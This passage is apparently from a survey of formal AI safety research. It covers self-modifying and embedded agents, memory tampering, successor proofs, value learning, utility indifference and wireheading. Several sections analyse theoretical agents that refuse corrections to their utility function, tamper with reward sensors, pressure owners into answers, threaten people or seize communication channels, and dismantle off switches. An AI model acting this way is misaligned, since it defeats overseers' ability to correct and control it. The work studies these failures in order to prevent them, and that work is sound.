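The realistic agent foresees that it would stop working and counts this as a loss, so it behaves as Omohundro expected. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are equally good by the original utility function. An optimal agent does not adopt a policy that would act worse after some possible observation, because that lowers the value of adopting it, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. They concede that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", because they judge it by its own value function.

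Everitt and colleagues showed that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is safe, even if the agent breaks ties at random. Hibbard had shown only that one optimal policy leaves itself alone. This weaker result also holds for the ignorant agent, which has a harmless choice among its equally valued ones but may not take it. A realistic agent may still modify itself, for example to run faster, and designers do not need to add a penalty for modifications, which might also deter useful ones. The agent might even adopt a policy that would act badly after histories it should never encounter.

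Everitt and colleagues conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless "if and only if" the agent anticipates the consequences and uses its current utility function. The "only if" covers just the combinations in the table, so other designs, such as one that penalizes every modification, might also be safe. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it. A real agent would have to learn this, perhaps doing damage in the process. Finally, the theorem assumes that neither utility nor observations depend on the modification itself. This again excludes the simpleton gambit, so a realistic agent might still accept a bribe to become a simpleton.

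The theorem does not stop the agent from tampering with its observations either. Everitt and colleagues note that the realistic chess agent will not reset its utility function but might alter the chess program to give a high reward for lost games. Preserving the utility function helps only if it was right to begin with, and this agent's utility function is the reward it receives, which altering the program would increase.

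A fixed goal also causes trouble when the agent needs to learn. A realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers its expected utility in the short run. If its designers meant its utility function to change as it learns what they want, it may rewrite itself to stop learning.

The agent will also resist designers who try to correct a mistake in the function. Suppose the corrected function would lead to behavior worth 0.9 per step by the corrected function but only 0.3 by the original. The agent scores both options with the original function, so it expects 3 from accepting the correction and 8 from refusing, and it refuses. It rejected the switch to "always 1" by the same calculation.

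## What changes when the agent is part of the world it acts on?

The agents that guard their code, or accept a bribe to become simpletons, run on an infinitely fast device outside the environment. The environment can rewrite their programs, but thinking takes them no time, as it would on any real machine. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this device and makes the environment compute the agent as well. According to MIRI, Orseau and Ring won an award for the best idea at that year's AGI conference.

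### Intelligence on a budget

Legg's universal intelligence measure ignores how much computation an agent needs. Orseau and Ring point out that AIXI, which scores highest on it, would compute forever and never act. In 1995 the computer scientist Stuart Russell had defined "bounded optimality", which takes computation into account. It considers only the programs that a particular computer can run. At each step the computer runs the program for a short time, such as 0.01 seconds, and takes a default action if the program has not produced an answer. The best agent is the program with the highest average utility over a chosen set of environments.

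Orseau and Ring combined the two definitions. They kept Russell's limits on time and memory and replaced his chosen set of environments with all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. They also let the program choose its successor at every step.

They then moved the agent into the environment in two stages. In the first, the environment stores the agent's code and memory and can overwrite both. Separate actions and observations are no longer needed, because whatever the agent does or sees is a change in that storage. In the second stage, the environment also runs the code, which gives the final measure:

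```
(1)  best agent     = the program π₁, at most l bits long, with the largest V(π₁)
(2)  V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁)   = sum over all πₜ of  ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [ γₜ · u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ) ]
```

Here πₜ is the agent's entire state at step *t*, both code and memory. The environment ρ gives the probability of each next state, *u* assigns a utility to the sequence of states so far, and γₜ is the weight of step *t*. Unlike the recursion for AIXI, line 2 has no maximum over actions, because the programmers choose only the first program and the environment produces every later state. The time limit is also gone, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. Only the length limit *l* remains, since the best first program might otherwise be infinitely long.

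Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a patch of cells, and its utility is 1 at each step as long as a pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Small moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. Suppose a glider will arrive at step 4. Program A can find a perfect way to dodge it but needs six steps. Program B immediately moves aside by a crude rule that works 70% of the time. Over 20 steps, counted equally, A scores 3 because the glider arrives before it finishes computing. B scores 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 3 = 14.9 on average. If computing took no time, A would score 20.

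The formula gives little guidance on how to build such an agent. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", the universe we live in. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) thought the model seemed to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubted it was a useful theory of intelligence because it assumed so little. The definition does at least account for the resources that thinking uses.

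### Can an agent trust its memory?

In the companion paper, *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring consider an environment that can alter the agent's memory but not its code. A universal agent's memory is its history, which this environment supplies in full at each step and may falsify.

The agent can detect some false histories by checking whether it would have taken each recorded action, but others pass this test. For example, the environment could let the agent act for ten steps, delete the last five from its history, change the last remaining observation, and then repeat the process. Every recorded action is still what the agent would have done after the recorded observations, but after 100 steps the agent remembers only 50.

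With a reliable clock, an agent could detect this trick, because the history would be too short. But a clock would not protect the prediction-seeking and reinforcement-learning agents. In some environments their behavior becomes predictable, so the environment can write a false history of the right length, with the right actions, any number of times.

Orseau and Ring argue that the knowledge-seeking agent can be fooled only finitely often. If the environment could always predict the agent's actions, the agent would never try some experiment, and so would never tell two possible worlds apart. This would contradict Orseau's proof that the agent learns the consequences of all its actions. They acknowledge that their argument doesn't rule out an environment that turns a true history into a convincing false one without predicting the agent.

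Memory tampering can also make random behavior better than any fixed rule. In one of their environments, the agent finds itself with the same memory at step 2 and at every later step until it earns a reward. The environment notes which action the agent takes at step 2 and afterwards pays 1 only for a different action. An agent that follows a fixed rule always does the same thing with the same memory, so it earns 0 forever, however intelligent it is. With two actions available, an agent that flips a coin earns a reward half the time. (Orseau and Ring give the average reward as 1 divided by the number of actions, which is right only for two. With ten actions, random choice would earn a reward nine times out of ten.)

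AIXI has no such need to randomize, because its history grows at every step and it is never in the same situation twice. Orseau and Ring compare their result to game theory, where a player may need to randomize to avoid being predictable. They designed their environment so that predictable agents do badly, so the result shows that random behavior can be necessary but not that it often is.

An agent that knows its memory may be false has a harder problem, because it doesn't know what it did before or even how many steps have passed. It must work out which environments would be likely to put it in its present memory state, *m*. If the agent only observes, they define the probability of *m* as

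```
P(m) = sum over all programs q, and all steps t at which q outputs m, of  w(q) · γₜ / Γ
```

where *w*(*q*) is the program's prior weight and Γ is the sum of all the γₜ. An environment that produces *m* often, or early, therefore counts for more.

If the agent also acts, the calculation becomes circular. To choose an action, it must predict what it will do next. But its future self will have forgotten the present and must consider every state it might have come from. Orseau and Ring broke the circle by giving equal weight to every possible sequence of past actions. This treats an intelligent agent's past actions as random, and they suspected that there might be no perfect way to assign these probabilities. They also noted that altering an AGI's memory might be a particularly effective way to change its behavior.

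### What should a copied agent expect?

If someone copies an agent, "the agent's future reward" no longer has a single meaning. In *The Multi-Slot Framework*, Orseau (2014) describes a world of slots, each roughly equivalent to a robot body and able to hold one agent. The environment can copy agents into other slots or delete them. The agents do not interact, which avoids the "grain of truth" problem, the difficulty of giving each agent a prior that includes the other agents' actual behavior.

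Orseau's *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (2014) uses this framework for two thought experiments. In the first, the agent can stay where it is for a reward *R′* or let the environment move it to another slot for a reward *R*. In the second, the environment copies the agent instead of moving it. The copy gets *R*, while the original gets 0 and is deleted one step later. Orseau compares AIXI with two agents that know the true environment. The copy-centered agent cares equally about all its direct copies, and the slot-centered agent cares only about the agent in one particular slot.

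| Agent | Accepts being moved | Accepts being copied, with the original deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-centered | If *R* > *R′* | If *R* > *R′*(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) |
| Slot-centered | Never | Never |
| AIXI | If *R* > *R′* | If *R* > *R′* |

The copy-centered agent demands a much higher reward for being copied because it counts the copy that earns nothing and disappears as half of its future. With a discount γ, always accepting is worth *R*/(2 − γ), and always staying is worth *R′*/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.9, the agent accepts only if *R* is more than 11 times *R′*.

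AIXI accepts for any *R* above *R′* because it never expects to be the one that is deleted. An original that gets 0 has evidence of what happens to originals, but it is deleted a step later along with that evidence, so the surviving copy remembers only successful trips.

Orseau puts the same question to people. Every night a machine duplicates you while you sleep. The copy in the blue room wakes up to $100,000, and the copy in the red room is painlessly killed. If you had been forced to do this for 1,000 nights and had always woken up in the blue room, would you agree to the next night? Your past survival is no evidence that you are safe, because anyone who could look back on those nights would have survived them.

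When Orseau restricted a slot-centered version of AIXI to worlds with this kind of copying, the agent followed its habits. It refused to be copied if it never had been, and it kept copying itself if it had been forced to do so for long enough. He described the agent's identity as "defined by habituation". His framework shows what follows from each definition of an agent's future, but not which definition is right.

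### Proving that a successor is safe

*Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) applied the space-time model to a machine that designs its own successors. Orseau and Ring had calculated the value of every possible program and chosen the best, which avoided the question of how an agent reasons about itself. A self-improving machine has to make a similar choice each time it rewrites itself. Unlike AIXI, it treats its future versions as part of the environment and must establish that they will act well.

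Fallenstein and Soares, both at MIRI, give their agent a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component they call the suggester, which the agent does not fully trust. The suggester proposes an action together with a formal proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the fallback. This agent does at least as well as its fallback, provided that everything provable from its axioms is true.

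Now suppose the suggester proposes a successor with the same design and axioms. To approve it, the agent must prove that the successor will also do at least as well as its fallback. This requires proving from its axioms that whatever those axioms prove is true. Löb's theorem (1955) rules this out, because a formal system can prove "if X is provable here, then X is true" only if it can already prove X. A system that could prove that statement for every X could therefore prove anything, including 0 = 1. An agent with standard axioms cannot approve even an obviously safe successor, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

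Giving the agent an extra axiom that its successors' proofs are reliable causes the opposite problem. Suppose its only goal is for a button to be pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or leave itself unchanged and wait. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent with only the standard axioms cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button.

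One partial solution uses a sequence of axiom systems, each strong enough to prove that the one below it is reliable. An agent that starts seven levels above the weakest system can rewrite itself seven times before reaching it. A better solution uses an infinite sequence in which each system can prove the next one reliable, but only for certain statements, such as "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world" for every *t*. This allows unlimited rewrites, but Fallenstein and Soares considered the general problem open.

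Schmidhuber's Gödel machine faces the same obstacle, and a second one because it rewrites itself only if it can prove the rewrite is strictly better. The machine cannot rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent. If they are, it might by luck accept a "proof" of the best possible policy without rewriting itself. So it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is, and the requirement meant to make its changes safe may prevent it from making any.

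The agents in these arguments reason by formal proof, which real machines may not do. Fallenstein and Soares reply that a machine may still use proofs when it needs high confidence in its successor's code. They add that the probabilistic system Paul Christiano and others designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle runs into almost the same procrastination paradox.

### AIXI in a real computer

Soares also argued on LessWrong in 2014 that AIXI*tl*, Hutter's finite version of AIXI, would not be an ideal agent even if someone could build it. If its output controls a robot's motors, it cannot change its own program, so it fails at simple games it could win only by doing so. For example, an examiner might read the program in advance and pay only if it is already committed to a certain move. If its output goes to its program storage instead, it can rewrite itself, but then it is no longer AIXI*tl* and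 the theorems about AIXI*tl* do not apply.

One commenter replied that Soares's simple program won only because its designer knew the rules of the game. An agent that started without that knowledge would probably overwrite itself with something useless before it learned not to. Another commenter suggested running AIXI*tl* inside a virtual machine. The robot would run whatever program AIXI*tl* produced and then restore AIXI*tl* from a backup, so AIXI*tl* could change the robot's code without destroying itself. He conceded that AIXI*tl* still would not understand that it could die, and that something might interfere with the backup.

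Researchers also disagreed about what AIXI could learn about its own hardware. Some programs in its prior simulate a robot much like the one it controls, so it could learn to predict what a cosmic ray would do to the robot's memory. But it would not give up even a small reward to prevent the damage, because the recursion it uses to choose actions ignores changes to its own program.

Soares accepted that a variant of AIXI*tl* might win his game, but thought it was better to study self-modification with a model made for the purpose. The backup design partly supports his view, because it works only when a person who understands the hardware has added the protection that AIXI*tl* lacks.

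### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI's prior predicts observations and rewards but takes the agent's actions as given. In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter tried the simplest repair, a "joint AIXI" that uses the universal prior to predict the entire history, including its own actions.

Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI on a very simple environment, which returns whatever bit the agent has just output. AIXI's usual prior learns to predict this environment. But they proved that for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct run of answers falls to zero. This happens because the universal prior's probabilities add up to less than 1. If the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. They do not know whether this extends to environments with randomness.

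The failure is a worst case, in which the agent takes a harmful sequence of actions that no program can generate and that joint AIXI might never choose. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because AIXI is harder to compute than any program in its prior, so the prior cannot contain an exact model of AIXI's behavior.

Reflective oracles, which researchers at MIRI introduced in 2015, get around this difficulty. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it, and it answers at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. An AIXI with such an oracle is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so it can include agents like itself among them. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, uses reflective oracles to solve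 the grain of truth problem that Orseau had avoided, and to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. But Wyeth and Hutter warn that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) is closer to Orseau and Ring's model. Its environment can simulate any algorithm, and the agent is one of the algorithms it simulates. The agent's behavior is a finite string, and the complexity of that string is the length of the shortest program that produces it when run on the environment itself.

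*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) shows that self-prediction can change what an agent does. Suppose two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its choice as separate from the world will defect, because it gets more by defecting whatever the other does. An agent that predicts its own actions along with everything else treats its choice as evidence of what the other will do. It expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

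Decision theorists have long disputed whether this is rational. Causal decision theorists object that one agent's choice does not cause the other's, while evidential decision theorists choose the action that would give them the most reason to expect a good outcome. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view and argue that the universal prior leads to it naturally. A universe containing two copies of one program takes fewer bits to describe than one containing two unrelated programs, so the agent starts out expecting others to resemble it. The cooperation depends on this expectation being right, since an agent that cooperates gets 0 if its supposed twin defects.

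## Can an agent learn what to value instead of being told?

Orseau and Ring made their agent part of its world, but its designers still fix its utility function before it starts acting. If they make a mistake, a realistic agent of the kind Everitt and colleagues describe will refuse correction. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed an agent that does not know which utility function is right and treats its experience as evidence about the answer. It appeared in the same conference proceedings as Ring and Orseau's paper on the delusion box.

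### The one goal of a reward maximizer

Legg and Hutter liked reward signals because trainers can reward any task. Dewey argued that the agent still has only one goal, which is to get reward. If an owner rewards a robot for tidy desks, the robot values tidy desks only as a way of getting reward, and it will stop tidying when it finds an easier way. Rewarding something else changes what the robot does for the time being but not its goal, so no schedule of rewards can make it want a tidy desk for its own sake.

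In a weak robot, nobody would notice the difference between maximizing reward and doing the intended task. An appendix to Dewey's paper, titled "Ultraintelligent Reward Maximizers Behave Badly" in the draft that circulated in April 2011, deals with agents strong enough for it to matter. The reward comes from something in the environment, often a person, so the agent learns to predict that person and may manipulate them. In Hibbard's summary of Dewey's argument, such agents modify their surroundings until they can score the maximum without doing what their designers intended. Hutter had listed manipulation and hacking in 2005 but thought hacking unlikely. Dewey expected such behavior and saw it as a reason to give up the reward signal.

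### A utility function over whole histories

Dewey's replacement follows Nick Hay, whose work on AIXI Legg had mentioned in his thesis. It scores only complete histories, which run up to some final step *m*:

```
(1)  next action = the a with the largest
         sum over all h_m of  P(h_m | ha) · U(h_m)
```

Here *h_m* is a complete history that might follow *ha*, P is the probability the agent gives it, and U is the utility function. Dewey called this agent an observation-utility maximizer. If U adds up the rewards recorded in the history, formula (1) describes a reward maximizer, but U can be any other function of the history.

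Dewey showed that any agent fits this form. The proof uses the agent's own program to define U, which assigns 1 to every history in which each action is the one the program would have chosen, and 0 to the rest. The form therefore fits a useless agent as well as a good one, and whether the agent is good depends entirely on the U its designers write. For the desk robot, a history is a long string of camera pictures and motor commands, and nobody knows how to write down which strings the owner would like.

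In Tim Tyler's Usenet thread *Learning What to Value* (2011), Curt Welch agreed with the appendix but thought its criticism also applied to Dewey's other designs. He argued that any real machine must have hardware that calculates the expected value and a part that picks actions to make the result large. He saw no difference between such a machine and a reward maximizer, and expected a clever enough one to tamper with its own calculator. Tyler thought the calculator's location made some difference. If it is inside the agent, designers can wire the goal in, whereas an agent with an outside trainer has to work out the goal from a signal.

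Dewey replied to such critics that an observation-utility maximizer, like the realistic agent, judges each future with its current utility function, so it does not try to make its calculator display a high number. Welch was right that the hardware can physically break, but he had not shown that the agent has a motive to break it.

Hibbard made a more technical objection, that a reward maximizer could copy any observation-utility maximizer if it received the whole utility as a single reward at the last step. Dewey replied that rewards in Hutter's model arrive from the environment, so nobody can fix their value by definition. In theory the two agents make the same choices. They behave differently once some device has to deliver the last reward, because the reward maximizer has a reason to seize the device.

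A fixed U can still fail if it depends only on observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent is an observation-utility maximizer that uses the delusion box to fake reaching its goal. U can also depend on the agent's actions, so designers could assign lower utility to every history in which the robot blinds its own camera, but only if they could recognize all the motor commands that would do it. Hibbard's rival design also uses a fixed function but calculates it from the agent's learned model of the world.

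### An agent that is unsure of its goal

Dewey's value learner replaces the single U with a set of candidates:

```
(2)  next action = the a with the largest
         sum over all h_m of  P₁(h_m | ha) · [ sum over all U of  P₂(U | h_m) · U(h_m) ]
```

P₁ has the same role as P in formula (1). P₂(U | *h_m*) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given the complete history. The bracket is therefore the average score of that history over all the candidate utility functions, each weighted by this probability.

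Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.7 to "the owner wants a tidy desk" and 0.3 to "the owner wants it left alone". Asking first lowers the robot's utility by 0.05, and the owner answers truthfully.

| Action | If the owner wants it tidy (0.7) | If the owner wants it left alone (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy now | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Leave it | 0.4 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Ask, then do as the owner says | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

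The robot asks, and it would still ask if the penalty for asking were almost 0.30. It asks only because it is unsure what the owner wants, though, so once it is more than 95% sure that the owner wants a tidy desk, it will tidy without asking.

The robot asks because P₂ depends on the complete history, including the owner's answer. Suppose it instead scored every future with its present beliefs. If the owner said "leave it", the robot would leave the desk alone but still score that outcome at 0.58. Asking would then be worth 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.58 − 0.05, or about 0.61, and the robot would tidy without asking.

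*Value learners & wireheading*, a critical post about Dewey's paper, points out that the bracket in formula (2) depends only on the history, so it is itself a utility function. The value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximizer with an unusually complicated U. Its goal never changes, but different parts of its fixed rule apply at different times, much as a drone that always delivers sandwiches to its customer flies to the office on some days and to the house on others.

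This explains why the value learner accepts correction on some points and not on others. It accepts an answer about the desk because P₂ already counts the answer as evidence. But if the designers wrote P₂ so that the flatmate's word counts as much as the owner's, the robot has no more reason to let them rewrite P₂ than another agent has to let them rewrite U.

### Pushing the owner

Now suppose the robot can also stand over the owner until the owner says "tidy". If P₂ treats that answer like any other, it assigns probability 1 to "the owner wants a tidy desk" in every history that follows. The robot then tidies and scores 1.00, assuming that pressuring the owner doesn't lower its score. Asking scores only 0.95, so the robot pressures the owner instead.

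A robot that reasoned properly about evidence would consider how likely the owner was to say "tidy" if the owner wanted the desk left alone. Such an owner would not say it in reply to an honest question, but any owner would after enough pushing, so an answer obtained by pushing carries no information and the probability stays at 0.7. Pushing is then worth 0.70, and the robot asks politely. *Value learners & wireheading* notes that Dewey makes a similar point: if the probabilities over utility functions are well behaved, an agent cannot deliberately raise one of them through its actions. But the designers have to make them well behaved, and if they simply write "whatever the owner says is right", the robot will push.

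Welch ran into a similar problem from the engineering side. He suggested putting sensors in people's brains and broadcasting their reward signals to robots, which would try to increase the total reward. He saw that the robots could block the broadcast or send out a fake one.

The post proposes testing such designs by asking whether the machine would gain from pressing a "magic button" that rewrote human brains. This case is harder than the pushy robot, because afterward the owner really does want a tidy desk and says so truthfully. Whether the robot has discovered the owner's wish or created it depends on whether P₂ refers to the wish before or after the button is pressed. Hibbard withdrew his own proposal over the same problem, a machine that makes people easy to satisfy. To fix this, the post suggests that the agent predict how its values will be updated with a model that leaves out the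 influence of its own actions. It concedes that this is "a sort of weird doublethink", though not so far from how people think about moral advice.

### Where the probabilities come from

Dewey left P₂ unspecified. For P₁, the universal prior will do in theory, and experience corrects it. Experience cannot correct P₂ in this way, because the robot observes what the owner says and does but never observes a utility, so it cannot check its rule for inferring utilities from that behavior. The designers must also choose the candidate utility functions. If they favor short ones, they run into the problem from Yudkowsky's argument with Hibbard, that the simplest rule that fits the examples may not be the intended one.

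*Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) also worked from AIXI and concluded that an agent must learn its values, with rewards used only to get the learning started. It found AIXI poorly suited to this because AIXI's values are predicted rewards and its model of the environment has no states to which other values could be assigned. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares considered learning from labeled examples and listed open problems rather than offering a method. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of its author, who values not having a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. An AI that learns from behavior would have to predict this value from the author's other values. The paper calls this the value generalization problem and looks for a solution in Bayesian models of how one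 person infers what another believes and wants.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought value learning to a much wider readership in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He asks the reader to imagine an AI whose final goal is to realize the values described in a sealed envelope. The AI has not read the description, so it gathers evidence about what those values are. His version of Dewey's formula scores possible worlds instead of histories, and includes a criterion that determines which utility function is correct.

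The envelope removes the robot's incentive to push the owner. Getting the owner to say "tidy" does not change the paper inside, so tidying afterward is still worth 0.70. But there is no actual envelope, so the difficulty is now in defining the criterion. Somebody has to specify, in terms a machine can use, whose wishes count and at what time. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* cites Bostrom's chapter on the subject and calls a solution vital.

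### Cake or death

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, analyzed an agent's incentive to steer its own learning, which he called motivated value selection. In his example, taken from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, an agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It assigns probability 0.5 to each of two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is right.

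The agent might score its future actions with its present values, as in the desk calculation that came to 0.61. Armstrong calls this the naive Cake or Death problem. In his example the agent doesn't ask, because asking is worth 1 and immediately causing three deaths is worth 1.5. Scored with the values the agent will have after the answer, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent would ask. In a footnote, he says Dewey's paper mixes the two ways of scoring because it does not distinguish between worlds that look the same to the agent.

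Even the right scoring can fail. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmers will answer "cake". If it asks, it bakes one cake and scores 1. If it doesn't, its values stay evenly split between cake and death, so it causes three deaths and scores 1.5. It therefore avoids the question, which Armstrong compares to plausible deniability. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would have a strong incentive to hear "cake" and would sacrifice other things to get that answer. It might choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or word the question ambiguously. In extreme cases it might threaten someone, or take over the communication channel and answer the question itself.

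The fault is that the agent knows what it will believe but does not believe it yet. An agent that follows the rules of probability cannot be in this position about ordinary facts. Someone who is certain that tomorrow's forecast will convince them of rain should expect rain now. Armstrong required the same for values and called it "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, the average of its future probabilities for each utility function must equal its present probability. Asking about the desk satisfies this, because 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, but pushing the owner does not, because the probability is then sure to rise to 1.

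Armstrong then found a case in which an agent follows the rule but still refuses to ask whether cake or death is right. The agent can make three of one and one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. Without asking, it would make three of the easier one, which has a 0.5 probability of being right, so its expected score is 1.5. It then learns that, if it asks, a reliable source will say "the right one is the hard one". It would then make only one and score 1, so it refuses to ask. This doesn't break the rule, because the setup treats cake and death alike and each keeps an average probability of 0.5.

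He therefore strengthened the rule so that it holds given any fact. If cake turns out to be the easy option, the agent already knows that the source would point to death, so it must value death whether or not it asks. Armstrong thought this was enough to stop an agent from gaining by manipulating its values. But he did not know how to design an agent that obeys the rule, and he suspected that the rule might be too strict to be useful.

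### The agent that doesn't mind

So Armstrong also described a cruder agent, which has one utility function at a time and does not care if its programmers replace it. The idea grew out of his 2010 work on an off switch. An AI that expects to be switched off has a reason to take control of the switch first. His solution was to adjust the AI's utility so that it valued being shut down exactly as much as carrying on, without giving it any false belief about the switch.

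For a change of goal, the agent pursues *u* until it receives a signal to pursue *v*. The signal passes through a random device that almost always lets it through. On the switch, the agent's utility becomes

```
v  −  E(v | the switch happens)  +  E(u | the device blocks the switch)
```

plus constants left over from earlier switches. E stands for the expected value. Suppose the desk robot expects 8 from a lifetime of tidying, and its owner is about to make it a guard for the owner's papers, a goal from which it expects 3. After the switch its utility is *v* − 3 + 8, which it expects to come to 8, the same as if nothing had changed. It has no reason to block the signal or hurry it along. If it first arranged matters so that guarding would bring 6, the formula would subtract 6 and the total would still be 8. After the switch the two corrections are fixed numbers, and the robot simply guards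 the papers as well as it can.

Indifference makes the robot act, before the switch, as if its present goal would last forever. If it can tidy the desk today for a gain of 0.6 or tomorrow for 0.7, it waits, even if it knows that it will no longer care about desks tomorrow, so the desk stays untidy. It would give up anything its future self will value for a tiny gain now. It also has no motive to look after the switching equipment, and would break up an off switch for parts if it needed them. In a 2015 paper on corrigibility, Soares, Armstrong and two colleagues added that it might build helper agents that lack the equipment.

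Armstrong's indifferent agent also has no desire to learn its owner's values. It accepts being told them but, unlike Dewey's robot, wouldn't ask about the desk. Designers could make it want to learn, which would disturb its indifference, though Armstrong thought they could calculate by how much. He left open the larger problem of getting the agent to arrive at values that are good for people.

### Reward as evidence

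Dewey had gone back to rewards by then. In a 2014 paper he stated the reward engineering principle, that as reinforcement learners become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that bring out the intended behavior becomes more important and more difficult. A robot that can only roll forward or turn has few ways to earn an unintended reward, though Ring and Orseau's circling robot found one. A robot that can do almost anything has many more, and fewer people are watching it. Arbital's *Reward engineering* borrowed the name for a kind of machine-learning research that replaces a goal that is hard to train for with an easier stand-in, for example by training an image generator to fool a system that tells real pictures from fakes. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes the usual practice as a cycle in which the designers reward something simple, the agent finds a loophole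 and the designers add more requirements. The paper links this cycle to the trend toward having machines learn the reward function.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) combined the two approaches. Its agent receives rewards but treats each one as evidence about the true utility function, which it tries to maximize. In the model, an action leads to a state *s* of the world. A "principal", such as a chess referee, sees the state and sends the state's true utility as an inner reward. The agent receives only its sensor's output, and it may have altered the sensor.

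This alone does not help, since Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent that updates on every reward in this way chooses exactly as an ordinary reward maximizer does. In their example, the chess agent assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function under which losing is worth −1 and 1/3 to one under which losing is worth 1. Both functions value a neutral position at 0. If the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1, only the second function fits the evidence. The agent would then be certain that losing is good, so it values the plan at 1.

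The remedy uses two sets of beliefs, both of which the agent needs anyway. B is what it expects its sensor to report in each state. C is what an honest principal would report, given how likely each utility function is. The agent may take an action only if B and C agree on the probability of every reward, in every state that the action might lead to. Everitt and Hutter call such actions consistency-preserving:

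```
allowed if   B(r | s) = C(r | s)   for every reward r and every state s that a might bring about
```

Losing with a jammed sensor fails the test, because B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while C assigns it 1/3. Losing with a working sensor passes and is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position at 0. In the desk example, the robot expects an honest question to bring the answer "tidy" with probability 0.7, which matches its beliefs about the owner. It expects pushing to bring "tidy" for certain, so the test rules out pushing without anyone having to list the forbidden kinds.

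Everitt and Hutter's main theorem is that, among allowed actions, the observed reward drops out of the value calculation:

```
V(a) = sum over all s and u of  B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)
```

The agent still learns from the reward when it arrives. In their analogy, you learn nothing about the milk by deciding to look in the fridge, but you do by seeing milk there. A self-deluding agent would look in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of its eyes.

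They also ran a toy experiment with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensors: honest, inverted, stuck at the worst reward or stuck at the best. The reward maximizer always chose a state with the sensor stuck at the best reward. The new agent worked out its prior over ten possible utility functions from two states whose sensors were known to be honest, and under most settings the test allowed it to choose only states with honest sensors. This confirms the algebra, but only in a world where the agent could go straight to any state.

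The result holds only under strict conditions. The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter had not extended it to a sequence of actions. B and C must agree wherever the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter sketched a way to arrange this for a finite list of utility functions but had no general method. They also assumed that sensors go wrong only if the agent deliberately tampers with them, and that at least one action passes the test. The test requires exact equality, so an agent whose estimates were slightly off might find every action forbidden. They left open how much error the design could tolerate.

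The agent may still tamper with its sensor in the neutral position. Both candidate functions predict a reward of 0 there, so it may jam the sensor at 0 and learn nothing. Everitt and Hutter expected the agent to have no reason to do this, and to prefer an informative signal. They say it may also jam the sensor at 0 in the lost position, but this is not allowed under their own definition, since both candidates rule out a reward of 0 there.

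The test can also forbid honest behavior. Suppose the owner is polite and always says "tidy", whatever the truth. The robot's prediction of the answer then differs from its belief about the owner's wishes, so the test forbids it to ask, even though nobody has tampered with anything. Their framework avoids this case by assuming that an untampered signal is truthful. They noted that systems which learn from people's actions or advice have the same incentive to manipulate their evidence, and hoped to adapt the test to such systems. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, later classified the ways a reward-seeking agent can come to pursue the wrong thing and suggested a remedy for each.

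### When the predictions run out

Dewey's formula (1) has a mathematical gap that stayed open for 14 years. It needs a probability for every complete history, but some programs in the universal prior stop producing output, so the probabilities of what happens next add up to less than 1. This hardly matters for ordinary AIXI, since a program that has stopped adds no more reward, but a utility function over whole histories has to assign a value to a history that breaks off.

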